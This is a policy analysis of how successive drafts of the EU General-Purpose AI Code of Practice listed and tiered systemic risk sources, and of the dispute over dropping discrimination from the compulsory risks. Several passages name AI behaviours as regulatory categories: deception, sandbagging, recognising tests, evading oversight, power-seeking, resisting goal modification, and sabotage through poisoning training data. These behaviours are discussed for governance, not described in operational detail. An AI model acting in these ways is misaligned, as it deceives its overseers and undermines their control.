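The Act's definition of risk supports CDT Europe's insistence on probability. But CDT Europe also treats a lack of evidence as a reason to give a risk low priority, which works poorly for a technology that changes every few months. Nobody can document the harm from an ability that no model has yet. The Code was to govern models released from August 2025, and what CDT Europe wrote about cyber offence in late 2024 is now outdated. Its case for including discrimination and privacy doesn't depend on that argument about evidence, because the Chairs could have added both without removing anything.

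In its evidence on privacy, CDT Europe also cited research showing that models memorise and reproduce personal data, and that larger models memorise more. Memorisation is a property of the model, much like bias or confabulation, but the draft did not list it among the capabilities or propensities, a gap CDT Europe did not point out. A provider told to assess privacy would have found no matching entry in either list.

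Other civil society groups made similar requests. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) wanted the Code to name "fundamental rights violations at scale" as a systemic risk. ALLAI wanted the list to include "broad impact on (a) fundamental right(s)", the displacement of workers, environmental damage, large-scale unfair competition, providers that become "too big to fail", and the loss of human agency.

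Brundage and Ball would have shortened the list instead. They would have dropped large-scale discrimination from the draft's six types and added new types only if these were measurable before deployment and extreme, for example causing the equivalent of more than $10 billion in damage. It is easier to put a monetary value on the damage from a power cut than on a violation of rights. They also wanted providers to measure each model's risk against that of models already available. Developers would then not be responsible for risks that exist anyway, but the baseline would rise with every release, so many small increases could add up without any one of them looking serious.

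Hugging Face proposed reorganising the risk types by how harm happens: unsuitable deployment in critical settings, threats to information security that come with scale, and abuse that AI makes much easier. It suspected that the existing list followed the safety policies of a few large developers, whose categories smaller firms and outside researchers could not easily test. Hugging Face has an interest in this argument because smaller developers are a large part of its user base. Still, it had found a real gap in the draft, which named lack of reliability as a source of risk but included little among its six main types that a provider could connect to an unreliable model. "Major accidents" appeared only among the further risks that providers might consider.

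Three respondents disagreed about how the taxonomy should treat automated AI research. ACM Europe TPC wanted the Chairs to remove it, arguing that faster AI development should not count as harmful to European science. Brundage and Ball would have kept it but focused it on what each new model adds, since developers already used models to write code and produce training data. Hugging Face called it neither a risk nor a hazard but at best a "risk factor" for other risks. Hugging Face was right under the draft's own definitions, because faster research causes harm only through the models it produces. That makes it a source of risk, and the draft's list of sources already included the ability to train other models.

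## December 2024: the second draft drops the word "dangerous"

The Chairs published their second draft on 19 December 2024. They renamed "Dangerous model capabilities" to "Model capabilities" and "Dangerous model propensities" to "Model propensities", and edited most of the entries under the two headings. Elsewhere in the draft, they changed the tiers that trigger safeguards, attaching them to risks instead of sources. This mattered more to providers than the edits to the list.

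The second draft also renamed Measures as Commitments and Sub-Measures as Measures. The list of sources moved from 6.3 to 3.4, with the capabilities in 3.4.1 and the propensities in 3.4.2.

### The capabilities

| First draft | Second draft | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber-offensive, CBRN, and weapon acquisition or proliferation capabilities | The same, with "other" before "weapon acquisition" | Wording only |
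| Autonomy, scalability, adaptability to learn new tasks | The same | None |
| Self-replication, self-improvement, ability to train other models | Self-replication, self-improvement, ability to train and develop itself or other models | Slightly wider |
| Persuasion, manipulation, deception | Persuasion and manipulation | Deception removed |
| Long-horizon planning, forecasting, strategising | The same | None |
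| Situational awareness | Self-reasoning, with a definition | Replaced |
| No entry here, but listed as a type of risk | Automated AI research and development | Added |

*Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* defines self-reasoning as a model's ability to reason about and modify its environment, including its own implementation. This is the only capability on the list with a definition, and the new term means something different from situational awareness. A model that behaves better because it notices it is in a test has situational awareness, but it would not meet the definition of self-reasoning if it could not change its own code.

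In another respect the definition is very broad. It covers an AI agent that tidies the files on a customer's computer, because the agent reasons about its environment and modifies it, though the Chairs probably did not have this in mind. The entry also overlaps with "self-improvement" and with a model's ability to "train and develop itself". If a model rewrote its own settings during a test, its provider could record the result under any of the three.

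Situational awareness was useful to list because a model's good behaviour in a test proves little if the model can tell the test from real use. The Chairs addressed part of this problem in Measure 10.4 of the second draft, under which signatories would strive for test methods that reduce the risk of "sandbagging" (a model deliberately doing worse than it could). The first draft had asked only for methods that avoid underestimating a model. A provider following the second draft would therefore still have had a reason to check whether its model recognised tests, even though situational awareness was no longer on the list.

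The first draft listed deception twice, as a capability and as a propensity, and the Chairs kept only the propensity in the second. The list is tidier, but it no longer prompts providers to test how well a model deceives on instruction, for instance when a fraudster tells it to pose as a bank adviser. "Persuasion and manipulation" probably covers that case, but a provider would have to infer this.

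### The propensities

| First draft | Second draft | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment with human intent and/or values | Misalignment with human intent and values | "Or" removed |
| Tendency to deceive | Tendency to "deceive" | Quotation marks added |
| Bias | Discriminatory bias | Narrower |
| Confabulation | Tendency to "hallucinate" | More familiar word |
| Lack of reliability and security | The same | None |
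| No entry | Lawlessness, with a definition | Added |
| "Goal-pursuing", resistance to goal modification, and "power-seeking" | The same | None |
| "Colluding" with other AI models/systems to do so | "Colluding" with other AI models/systems | Stray ending removed |
| No entry | Mis-coordination or conflict with other AI models/systems | Added |

Several of these changes are corrections. The second draft removes the stray ending from "colluding" and makes the quotation marks around "deceive" match those around "power-seeking". Replacing "and/or" with "and" made the entry on misalignment slightly worse. Read literally, it covers only a model that departs from both human intent and human values, which excludes a model that helps a fraudster as its user intends. The Chairs probably didn't intend to change the meaning.

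"Discriminatory bias" is narrower than "bias", which could also cover a model that favours one political party or one supplier's products. The new wording fits large-scale illegal discrimination, one of the "selected" risks that the draft required every signatory to treat as systemic. The Chairs now described this risk as arising "from model propensities".

The second draft also adds a definition of lawlessness. Laws bind people and companies, so a model cannot, strictly speaking, break one. The draft therefore calls a model lawless if it acts without reasonable regard to the legal duties that "similarly situated persons" would have, or to the legally protected interests of the people it affects. For example, an AI agent collecting unpaid bills for a company might threaten debtors with prison. A human debt collector who did that would be breaking the law in many countries, so the agent's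 behaviour counts as lawless, whoever is legally responsible for it.

Mis-coordination is roughly the reverse of collusion. Two pricing agents collude if they keep prices high together, while two purchasing agents from neighbouring hospitals fail to coordinate if they outbid each other for a scarce medicine until neither hospital can afford enough of it. A provider could easily miss both problems if it tested one copy of its model at a time. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a later legal analysis, includes coordination failures and collusion among the Code's risk sources that closely match the problems of governing AI agents.

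The Chairs also gave propensities more weight outside the list. Under the first draft, a provider had less need for comprehensive measures if its new model would show the same "high-impact capabilities" as models already in safe use. The second draft required similar propensities as well as similar capabilities, so an equally capable model that deceived its users more often would no longer have qualified. Measure 10.4, previously about drawing out a model's capabilities, now also covered its propensities and effects.

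### The Chairs' explanation

The Chairs explained their changes to the taxonomy in a box after the list, writing that they had "clarified that model capabilities are not risks in themselves" and that providers should still consider capabilities in risk analysis. They did not mention the word "dangerous" or the headings. The clarification is a reasonable explanation for dropping the word, because the two changes fit together well, but that link is an inference.

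The Chairs also added a matching sentence to the list itself. They repeated that many of the capabilities are important for beneficial uses, then wrote that if a model shows them, this "does not necessarily mean that the model poses systemic risk". *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* included the first point but not the second.

The new sentence does not exempt any provider from the rules. The list applies only to models that the AI Act already classifies as general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk", and under Article 51 high-impact capabilities are enough for that classification. The sentence can therefore only concern what a provider finds when it assesses such a model. Its wording is unfortunate, because "poses systemic risk" is so close to the legal label these models already have that a provider could misread the sentence as an exemption.

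The Act and the Chairs do not contradict each other, because they use capabilities for different purposes. Legislators needed a quick way to decide which models to examine closely, and capability is a workable proxy for risk. A provider that is already examining its model closely can assess the risk more directly.

The Chairs reason in part that a capability can contribute to harm without being enough to cause it, and they are right. For example, a model that finds software flaws leads to an attack only if an attacker gets access to it, the model complies, and the target has not yet fixed the flaw.

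The other part, that many capabilities serve both good and bad purposes, is also true, although much more so of forecasting than of help with weapons. Even for CBRN risks, the Chairs noted that their description was "without prejudice to legitimate scientific research".

Neither point quite shows that "dangerous" was the wrong word. People call petrol dangerous without meaning that it will explode or that nobody should own any, and a capability can likewise be dangerous without being a risk in itself. The better argument against the old heading is that it applied the word equally to everything on the list, from nerve agents to demand forecasts. Removing the word solves this, but the new heading doesn't show that some entries deserve much more attention than others. ACM Europe TPC had asked the Chairs to explain when planning and forecasting count as dangerous, and the second draft still contained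 no threshold for that.

The Chairs also made sure that providers could not use the softer wording as an excuse for inaction. The preamble to the safety section now referred to the precautionary principle, which in EU law allows action before the scientific evidence is complete. Signatories would recognise the principle's importance, especially for risks that cannot yet be fully assessed with the available data.

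### Does the reasoning hold for propensities?

The Chairs gave no separate reason for dropping "dangerous" from the propensities. Their explanation and the new sentence both refer only to capabilities, and 3.4.2 contains nothing similar.

The argument that a source is not enough on its own to cause harm still applies. A power-seeking model with no tools, no internet access and few users has few ways to gain power. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025), a study of how well existing AI tests match the Code, describes propensities as what a model is likely to do "in certain situations", so a propensity that looks alarming in one setting may never appear in another.

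But a propensity usually leads to harm more directly than a capability does. A capability does damage only when a person or the model's own tendencies put it to bad use, while a bad tendency can do damage that nobody intends. If a model acts lawlessly in one of every 100,000 tasks and its customers give it ten million tasks a day, it will act lawlessly about 100 times a day, even with no malicious users.

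The argument from beneficial uses carries over much less well, and the answer depends on the entry:

- **Goal-pursuing** is useful in any long task.
- **Resistance to goal modification** can be good or bad. An agent should resist a stranger who hides new instructions in an email, but not a developer who is trying to correct it.
- **Power-seeking** is harder to defend. An agent may properly rent another server when its owner has allowed it to, but the term normally suggests gathering more resources or influence than the task needs.
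- **Lawlessness** has no good version, because the Chairs defined it as a lack of reasonable regard for legal duties or for other people's protected interests.
- **Hallucination and unreliability** have no beneficial use, but most instances are too minor to call dangerous.

The word "dangerous" would therefore have fit some of these tendencies better than it fit most of the capabilities. The old heading still made the minor faults sound worse than they were, and the Chairs could have defended the change for that reason. Perhaps they just wanted the two headings to match.

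### Where "dangerous" survived

The phrase "dangerous capabilities" appears once more in the second draft, in Measure 10.11, which was voluntary. The Chairs encouraged providers to estimate when future models might show such capabilities by running "scaling law" experiments, which use results from smaller models to predict the performance of larger ones.

The word "dangerous" in the second draft's passage on scaling laws is unlikely to be a leftover, because the same passage in the first draft referred only to "capability gains". Someone added the word in the same draft that dropped it from the headings. New text in Measure 10.4 also contains the phrases "harmful capabilities" and "harmful propensities". The Chairs evidently had no general objection to this kind of language. They may have thought it unsuitable only as a heading for the whole list, or different people may have written the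 different parts.

### A firmer duty to consider sources, with a loophole

In the first draft, signatories considered the listed sources "particularly relevant". In the second, they "commit to considering" them when they analyse the systemic risks they have identified. The commitment appears at the start of 3.4 and again above both the list of capabilities and the list of propensities. The wording seems to require signatories to consider every entry.

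Measure 8.1, which sets out how to do the analysis, is weaker. It requires signatories to identify the sources of each risk, but in doing so they "may consider" the sources in 3.4. In a dispute, a provider would naturally cite 8.1 and the AI Office 3.4. The two measures are consistent if identifying sources is compulsory and using the list is optional, but then the commitment in 3.4 means very little.

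This was probably an accident. The Chairs admitted in their opening statement that they had focused more on individual provisions than on making the parts fit together. In *Next Steps in Addressing Systemic AI Risk*, a comment for the think tank cep, Küsters (2025) called the draft a significant improvement but complained of ambiguous language, which the rules on sources certainly contain.

Even without 8.1, it is hard to know what "considering" would have required. Signatories had to commit to *treating* the selected risks as systemic but only to *considering* a further set, and MediaLaws' *AI Code of Practice 2nd draft analysis*, a legal commentary from February 2025, found the effect of that distinction unclear. The same doubt applies to sources. The Chairs attached performance indicators to many parts of the second draft, but none to the taxonomy or to the commitments on identifying,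 analysing and evaluating risks, so a provider could have written one sentence about each source and claimed to have considered them all.

### Tiers move from sources to risks

Under the first draft, providers had to sort the sources they identified into tiers of severity. Under Measure 4.2 of the second draft, they had to set "risk tiers" for each systemic risk. At least one tier for each risk had to mark the level the provider would consider unacceptable, potentially in the absence of safeguards, and the provider had to justify its choice. The Chairs had asked in November whether "severity" might seem to leave out probability, and the change to "risk" also addressed that question.

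This solved two problems with the earlier draft. Nobody would have to say at what point "adaptability to learn new tasks" becomes intolerable, and providers would grade the combined effect of several sources.

The other steps changed to match. Under Measure 4.3, providers would describe safeguards for each risk tier. For an unacceptable tier, they would explain why they expected the safeguards to reduce the risk to an acceptable level with a margin of safety. Under Measure 4.4, they would estimate when they would build a model that reached each remaining tier. Measure 4.4 also kept the first draft's indicators in a smaller role, as milestones that a provider expects to see before its models reach a tier.

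The Chairs did not explain why they moved the tiers. They wrote that they had gathered requirements from different parts of the Code and wanted to "better clarify the role of risk tiers". Their primary goal for risk assessment in general was to align the measures with existing risk management standards. That is a plausible reason for the move, since risk managers ordinarily estimate a risk's level and compare it with limits set in advance. Commitment 9 of the second draft describes this comparison.

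Torchio and Goodger (2025), in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, a brief for the European Policy Centre, also write that the second draft introduced "tiers", by which they mean the division between selected and additional risks. In December 2024, large-scale illegal discrimination was one of the five selected risks, so the division did not make it optional, contrary to what they write.

A great deal of work depended on which tier a risk fell into. The Chairs proposed these targets as preliminary examples:

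| What the provider measures | Highest risk tier | Lower risk tiers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of evaluations that are state of the art | 80% | 50% |
| Engineering hours spent on drawing out the model's full abilities, relative to its largest internal non-safety project | 75% | 33% |
| Share of relevant evaluations repeated every six months | 100% | 50% |
| Share of risks monitored after release | 75%, each in at least three ways | 50%, each in at least one way |

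A provider could therefore have saved a lot of money by placing a risk one tier too low, so the definition of the tiers mattered. Measure 4.2 let providers define them by harmful scenarios, expected harm, the expected scale and type of use, model capabilities, or a mixture of these. Providers could thus go back to measuring a risk by its sources, such as model capabilities.

### One capability under both drafts

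Two invented companies, Larch and Quarry, illustrate the difference. Each has a model that is good at finding software vulnerabilities. In a test with 100 flaws that are not publicly known, each model finds 40. Larch licenses its model only to organisations that maintain widely used software, checks who they are, and requires them to fix what they find. Quarry sells access to anyone with a credit card and connects its model to a command line and the internet.

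**Under the first draft**, both companies begin with cyber offence, which the Chairs had defined loosely as risks related to offensive cyber capabilities "such as vulnerability discovery or exploitation". The description of the risk therefore already includes finding flaws. Each company maps the capability, uses the test score of 40 as its indicator, and assigns a severity tier. If they use the same scale, they get the same tier and must then match safeguards to it. They differ only under other sources, such as tool access and release strategy, each of which has its own tier. The tier system includes no method for combining these tiers into a single judgement.

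The second draft defines cyber offence as risks from capabilities that "could enable large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks", including attacks on critical infrastructure. It now gives automated discovery of vulnerabilities as an example of what might contribute to these risks. Each company works out how such an attack could happen. At Quarry, a criminal could open an account, have the model search the software that hospitals use, and attack before the manufacturer can issue a fix. At Larch, the criminal would first have to pass the identity checks or steal the model.

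Suppose both companies define their unacceptable tier as one in which a small criminal group without experts can shut down several hospitals at once. Quarry's model reaches that tier unless the company adds safeguards. Quarry might restrict the hacking functions to vetted customers. If it cannot reduce the risk enough, the conditions it set under Measure 13.1 should prevent the release. Larch's model may fall into a lower tier, even though it scores the same on the test.

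If they define the tier by capability, as Measure 4.2 allows, and set the limit at 30 flaws out of 100, both models are over the limit, and the result looks much like that of the first draft.

This second method is cruder, but anyone with access to the models can repeat the test and check the number. An estimate of the chance that criminals will shut down several hospitals is a guess, and the company making it has a commercial interest in the result. MediaLaws made a similar complaint about election interference, arguing that providers would have too much room to decide whether manipulation had reached the threshold. It cited Romania, where the authorities annulled an election after accusations that pro-Russian campaigns had used TikTok to influence it. If officials struggle to establish this after an election, an AI company will find it even harder to quantify the risk beforehand.

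A capability limit also protects against changes of plan. If a company with Quarry's business model buys Larch, Larch's test score stays the same but its scenario analysis becomes useless. The most sensible approach is probably the mixture the Chairs permitted, in which a capability score triggers closer study and a scenario determines which safeguards are necessary. But the Chairs did not require it, and two providers with identical models could have ended up in different tiers because they defined the tiers differently. The Chairs wanted tiers on a scale comparable across signatories, but only "where possible".

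### Automated AI research becomes a capability

In November 2024, the Chairs listed the automated use of models for AI research and development as one of six types of systemic risk. They feared that it could speed up AI development and lead to "unpredictable developments" of the most advanced models. In December, they moved it from the list of risks to the end of the list of capabilities.

The second draft also made automated AI research part of another risk. It renamed "loss of control" as "loss of human oversight" and described it as the inability to oversee and control powerful autonomous AI. Its examples include models that evade oversight, a tendency to "deceive", and capabilities for automated AI research. The phrase about unpredictable developments moved to this risk almost unchanged.

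The Chairs did not explain why they reclassified it, but the change makes sense under the draft's definitions, because faster research causes harm only through the models it produces.

The placement is a little narrow, because automated research could also hasten the arrival of a model that helps people make biological weapons, even if humans supervised every step of its development. The Chairs did include cases where loss of oversight leads to other systemic risks, but in this example nobody has lost oversight. A provider would have to identify the connection when analysing CBRN risks, using the entry in the list of capabilities.

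The new entry also overlaps with the older one on the ability to "train and develop itself or other models". A model that follows a known method to train a smaller model has the older capability, while one that invents a better method is doing research. In practice, a provider would probably test for both together.

The move weakened enforcement. If automated research had remained a selected risk, every signatory would have had to define a tier at which it became unacceptable. Under the second draft, signatories needed such a tier only for loss of human oversight. A cautious provider could have based that tier partly on how much research its model could do without people checking the work, but another could have based it entirely on whether the model resists being shut down, and so set no limit on automated research.

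## March 2025: the third draft and the dispute over fundamental rights

The Chairs published the third draft on 11 March 2025. They lengthened the list of sources and told signatories to use it, whereas the second draft had allowed signatories to ignore it. They also removed large-scale illegal discrimination from the risks that every signatory had to assess, although "discriminatory bias" stayed among the sources. The removal drew much more public criticism than the list of sources did.

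The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) presents the draft as four documents. The list of systemic risk sources is in an appendix to the fourth, on safety and security, so anyone who read only the overview of commitments would have missed it.

### The capabilities

Appendix 1.4 of the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2025) keeps the headings "Model capabilities" and "Model propensities". The list of capabilities grew from seven entries to thirteen, partly because the Chairs split some of the earlier entries.

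| Second draft | Third draft | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber-offensive, CBRN and other weapon capabilities | Offensive cyber capabilities; CBRN and other such weapon capabilities | Split in two |
| Autonomy, scalability, adaptability to learn new tasks | Autonomy; capability to adaptively learn new tasks | Split in two; scalability moved to the third category |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Capabilities to manipulate, persuade, or deceive | Deception restored |
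| Long-horizon planning, forecasting, and strategising | The same, with "or" | Wording only |
| Self-reasoning, including the ability to modify itself and its environment | Self-reasoning, including the ability to know if it is being evaluated | Modification removed, awareness of tests added |
| Self-replication, self-improvement, ability to train and develop itself or other models | Capabilities to self-replicate, self-improve, or modify own implementation environment | Training other models removed, modification added |
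| Automated AI research and development | The same | None |
| No entry | Capability to evade human oversight | Added |
| Modalities, in the third category | Capability to process multiple modalities | Moved here |
| No entry | Capability to use tools, including "computer use" | Added |
| No entry | Capability to control physical systems | Added |

Several of these changes fix weaknesses in the December list. An agent that tidies a customer's files no longer counts as self-reasoning just because it modifies its environment. The third draft restores the most useful part of "situational awareness", the ability to tell a test from real use, which the second draft had dropped. Providers also have a reason again to check how well a model deceives when instructed to.

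The third draft separates a model's skill at using tools and physical systems from its access to them. Earlier drafts had treated the two as one. The third draft lists the skill as a capability and keeps access in the third category, because a model may be skilled at operating a web browser without having access to one.

The Chairs also created a new overlap between deception, self-reasoning and evading human oversight. Their glossary defines deception as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others, and gives the example of a model that detects that it is being tested and underperforms. A provider that found its model doing this could record it under any of the three.

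### The propensities

There are still nine propensities, and the Chairs changed four of them:

- **Misalignment** is now with human intent "or" values, which again covers a model that helps a fraudster exactly as its user intends.
- **Tendency to "deceive"** became a "tendency to deploy capabilities in harmful ways", with manipulation and deception as examples.
- **Lack of reliability and security** became "lack of performance reliability". Security now appears only in the third category.
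- **Resistance to goal modification** now has the word "harmful" in front of it, so an agent that ignores a stranger's hidden instructions no longer fits the description.

The new entry on harmful ways is the least satisfactory of these. It expresses the relation between the two lists well, but it is so broad that it covers power-seeking, collusion and most of the other propensities. Nobody can test for "harmful ways" in general.

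The Chairs left "discriminatory bias" as it was.

### What the Chairs said about the list

The Chairs wrote one sentence about the changes to the sources, saying that they had "refined" the section and added descriptions and examples where needed. They did not give a reason for any individual entry.

The third draft labels one passage in the list "potential material for future Recital". This passage is the reminder that many capabilities have beneficial uses and that a model showing them does not necessarily pose a systemic risk. In the final Code, it would have moved to the preamble, away from the entries it qualifies.

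The third draft drops the old definition of a source without replacing it in the new glossary. The appendix refers only to "potential sources of systemic risk", and the word "potential" corrects the old definition's main fault. The word "dangerous" also reappears outside the list, in a note on forecasting where the Chairs explained that providers would now forecast "dangerous capabilities" instead of whole risk tiers.

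The same notes are the best public guide to the 336 responses to the second draft. According to the Chairs, respondents said that "loss of control" was a clearer name than "loss of human oversight", that risk tiers did not suit every risk, and that capabilities are easier to predict than outcomes such as widespread economic damage. The Chairs acted on all three points. Their notes do not mention any request about the entries in the list of sources. The public remarks of Brando Benifei, who had led the European Parliament's work on the Act, do not show whether anyone made such a request either. When he briefed fellow members on the second draft in February, his "serious concerns" were about the transparency of training data, according to Agence Europe's *Second version of AI Code of Practice struggles to align*.

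### A compulsory starting point

The December draft committed signatories to considering the listed sources, but its measure on risk analysis made using the list optional. Measure II.3.2 of the third draft is firmer. It requires a signatory to write, for each risk it has selected, at least one scenario describing how the model could lead to harm. The scenario must include the sources of the risk "based on, at least," the ones in Appendix 1.4.

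Providers use these scenarios to estimate the level of risk, and run model evaluations for indicators of how close a model is to a risk tier. They then compare the result with criteria they set in advance. Quarry, the invented company that sells a flaw-finding model to anyone with a credit card, would have had to write down how a criminal might use the model against hospitals, and consider its skill with tools and number of users as well as its test score.

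The Chairs also allowed providers to define tiers by propensities. One of their two examples, for loss of control, is a model that sabotages future models by poisoning their training data. This tier depends on what a model does, so a test of capabilities alone would not show whether a model had reached it.

The draft still left some room for evasion, because a signatory could satisfy the minimum with a single scenario per risk, and the draft does not specify how many of the sources a signatory had to discuss. The Chairs had also dropped the aim of a scale comparable across signatories, because it conflicted with the freedom to define tiers differently, and removed the performance indicators, in several places because companies could game them too easily.

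### How discrimination lost its place

The third draft reduced the selected risks from five to four: cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The fifth, discrimination, moved to Appendix 1.2, "Other types of risks for potential consideration", where "risk to non-discrimination" is listed with privacy, freedom of expression and sexually abusive material. The Chairs also rewrote the manipulation risk, which in the second draft had concerned "fundamental rights or democratic values", with election interference as an example. It now concerned distorting people's decisions in a way that causes significant harm on a large scale, and "risk to democratic processes" moved to Appendix 1.2.

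Critics described the risks in Appendix 1.2 as optional, which is only partly accurate. Under Measure II.3.1, signatories "shall" select any other systemic risk that their model can reasonably be foreseen to pose, if that risk is specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. But the Chairs invited the criticism by describing the Appendix 1.2 risks in their own note as ones that "providers may choose to assess and mitigate in the future".

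The condition that a risk be specific to high-impact capabilities matters more than the label. Suppose a provider finds that its model marks down job applications written in a regional dialect. Recruiters use the model, so the provider can foresee discrimination on a large scale. But smaller and older models have the same fault, so the provider concludes that the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities and ends its assessment of discrimination.

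"Discriminatory bias" is still on the list of sources, but the provider has to use the list mainly to explain risks it has already selected. Bias might help to explain harmful manipulation, which under the draft includes exploiting people because of protected characteristics such as age or disability, but bias has little to do with nerve agents or attacks on power stations. The provider would therefore know about the bias without having to decide how much was acceptable.

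Measure II.3.1 also lists Appendix 1.4 among the considerations that may lead a provider to select further risks. A provider that had measured serious bias would find it awkward to explain why it had not selected discrimination, particularly since it must document its selection in the report on the model. But even if it selected discrimination, it would not have to set a tier at which that risk became unacceptable, because the third draft requires such tiers only for the four risks that every provider must select.

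The third draft's taxonomy is uneven because discriminatory bias no longer has a matching risk that every provider must assess.

### "Specific to the high-impact capabilities"

The Chairs gave two main reasons for shortening the list of risks. They wanted to keep only risks specific to high-impact capabilities, and they thought some of the others, though serious, were "better addressed" through other laws.

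The first reason rests on Article 3(65) of the Act, which defines systemic risk in those words. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) makes the most detailed case against the Chairs' reading. CDT argues that the Act already uses high-impact capabilities to decide which models fall under the rules, and that applying the test again to each risk lets providers ignore harm that comes from a model's enormous reach rather than its novelty.

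The politicians who had negotiated the Act made the same argument two weeks after the draft appeared. Benifei, Artigas, Voss and colleagues (2025), in *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code*, told the Commission's vice-president for technology that the draft confused the criteria for classifying a model with the risks its provider must assess. The eight signatories included members of four political groups and Carme Artigas, who had represented the member states in the final negotiations. They wrote that making the assessment of risks to rights and democracy voluntary "was never the intention", and that a code must not narrow the essential rules of a law because only the legislature can settle them. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI model providers see EU legislators raise 'great concern'*, reported that they objected to the draft's whole hierarchy of systemic risks.

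The text is less "crystal clear" than the negotiators claimed, although they know best what they meant. When Benifei and colleagues quote the definition of systemic risk, they include the part about fundamental rights but leave out the part about high-impact capabilities. A risk has to meet both conditions, so the Chairs' reading was better on this point.

Discrimination may still meet the test. Recital 110 of the Act lists harmful bias and discrimination among the risks to consider. Discrimination is also plausibly linked to capability, because companies use a model to screen thousands of applicants when it is good enough to do the work. A weaker model would not be used this way, so it could not discriminate on that scale. CDT also cites evidence that bears on the Chairs' own argument. Research on dialect found that larger models understood African American English better but were more prejudiced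 against its speakers. If some kinds of bias get worse as models grow, providers cannot dismiss them as an old problem that advanced models merely inherit.

The Chairs' approach is also difficult to apply to some models. Under Article 51, the Commission can place a model under the systemic-risk rules because its *impact* is equivalent to that of the most advanced models, even if its capabilities are not. It is hard to say which risks would be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of such a model. This problem comes partly from the Act itself, but the third draft makes it worse by making that phrase a condition for assessing any risk outside the four.

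The Chairs had also removed three practical considerations that they had used in December to choose risks: whether major international frameworks recognise a risk, whether a provider can assess it, and whether anyone has done so before. They explained that such considerations change over time and depend on the provider. Discrimination does well on all three, arguably better than loss of control. Without them, the choice of risks depended more on the link to advanced capabilities, where discrimination is weakest.

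### Would other laws have filled the gap?

The Chairs named four sets of rules that could deal with the risks they had left out. CDT found gaps in each:

| Rules | Gap, according to CDT |
|---|---|
| The AI Act's rules on AI systems | They do not cover every product built on a model, and the maker of a high-risk product answers only for risks it can reduce through the product's design or by supplying technical information |
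| General Data Protection Regulation | Regulators must decide case by case whether it covers a model, and how its duties apply to models is still under discussion |
| Digital Services Act | The duty to assess risks to rights falls only on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU |
| Digital Markets Act | It covers only companies designated as "gatekeepers" and does not require them to assess risks to rights |

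The Chairs' argument is strongest when applied to the AI Act's rules on systems. The Act classes recruitment software as high-risk and requires its maker to manage the risks. The maker can test several models and reject the most biased one. But it cannot retrain the model, and CDT points out that it would have learned little from the model's provider. The third draft required providers to document how they look for bias, but not to share this with the companies building on the model, so each company using a biased model would have had to discover the fault for itself.

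Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, compared general-purpose models to car engines, arguing that it makes sense to regulate the engine instead of certifying each vehicle built with it. Regulators also approve complete vehicles, which makes the comparison more useful, because a faulty engine and a badly designed car are different problems and both need checking.

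Appendix 1.2 of the draft lists "risk to the environment" under risks to society, so CDT was wrong to write that the draft omitted environmental risk altogether.

### What civil society groups feared

Sixteen organisations and individuals, including the 5Rights Foundation, ARTICLE 19 and CDT's Brussels office, signed a joint letter, *Civil society's urgent warning*. They feared that providers would choose which risks to study instead of looking for the ones their models posed. They also feared that outside assessors would then examine only the chosen risks, and that providers could withhold information about the rest from their customers.

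The signatories also responded to an explainer that the Chairs had published with the draft. According to the letter, the Chairs wanted to make compliance "as easy as possible" by building on safety frameworks that many companies already used. The signatories replied that all but one of the company frameworks cited in the explainer failed to deal meaningfully with human rights and child sexual abuse material. This is a good reply because, although existing practice shows what companies can do, a law that required only what they already did would have little purpose.

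The letter is less precise about what the Chairs had changed. It describes the risks from child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images as downgraded along with fundamental rights. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* had already left those risks off the selected list. Under that draft, Signatories would "commit to considering" them when looking for additional risks, which the third draft changed to "potential consideration". The third draft downgraded discrimination much more.

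CAIDP called the new status of fundamental rights "unacceptable" and contrary to Article 56(4) of the Act. Under that paragraph, codes should take due account of the interests of affected people, which lends the complaint some support but does not determine which risks must be compulsory. The European consumer organisation BEUC was more measured in its *Feedback to third draft of the AI Act's Code of Practice* (2025). It thanked the Chairs for a workshop with civil society on 24 March and accepted that little could still change, but named the systemic risk taxonomy as one of its two main concerns, along with transparency. It also argued that the Act left ample room for stronger consumer protection.

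Providers' duties under the Act stayed the same when discrimination was removed from the selected list. The third draft's preamble states that providers remain responsible for assessing and mitigating systemic risks even where the Code contains no commitment to do so. A provider that ignored discrimination might therefore have followed the Code and still broken the law, if the AI Office took the negotiators' view. But few companies would have spent much on a risk that the Chairs had told them they "may choose" to assess. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote a sample safety framework for an imaginary developer, based mainly on the third draft. The framework sets out the same four risks as the selected list as known and unacceptable.

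### The response, and a complaint from the other side

The Commission did not defend the change in public. A spokesperson said only that it would answer the negotiators' letter and "reserves its position" until the final draft (Meyer, 2025, *Don't water down Europe's AI rules to please Trump, EU lawmakers warn*). Marietje Schaake, one of the Chairs and a former member of the European Parliament, told Meyer that the letter was strong on the scope of the law and contained suggestions for improving the Code's language. Benifei, who had met the AI Office's experts on the day he sent the letter, was optimistic that they would reverse the changes. However, the final Code kept the same four compulsory risks, according to a summary by the Washington research centre CSET.

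Providers had their own objections to the Code. The law firm Slaughter and May noted that several large ones had said they would not sign the second draft. The fullest published response to the third draft's risks from that side of the debate came from Hugging Face, which complained about the risks that had stayed. It accepted cyber offence as concrete enough to measure and mitigate, but thought the other three presented developers of open models with "an impossible challenge":

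- **CBRN.** It cited a study that had found no immediate biological risk from current language models and called for better methods of studying future ones.
- **Harmful manipulation.** It saw no convincing evidence that better models played a major part in online misinformation. It also objected that developers would decide for themselves what counted as "harmful" and as "manipulation", although their commercial interests might conflict with public health.
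- **Loss of control.** It considered this closer to science fiction than to a plausible hazard.

Hugging Face argued that a developer cannot prove it has been careful about a risk when scientists do not agree on how to measure that risk. It said a large company could still produce something that looks like an assessment, but a small team that works in the open and relies on published methods could not. It also doubted the Chairs' expectation that the rules would cover only 5 to 15 companies, because smaller teams were increasingly building models as good as the best ones.

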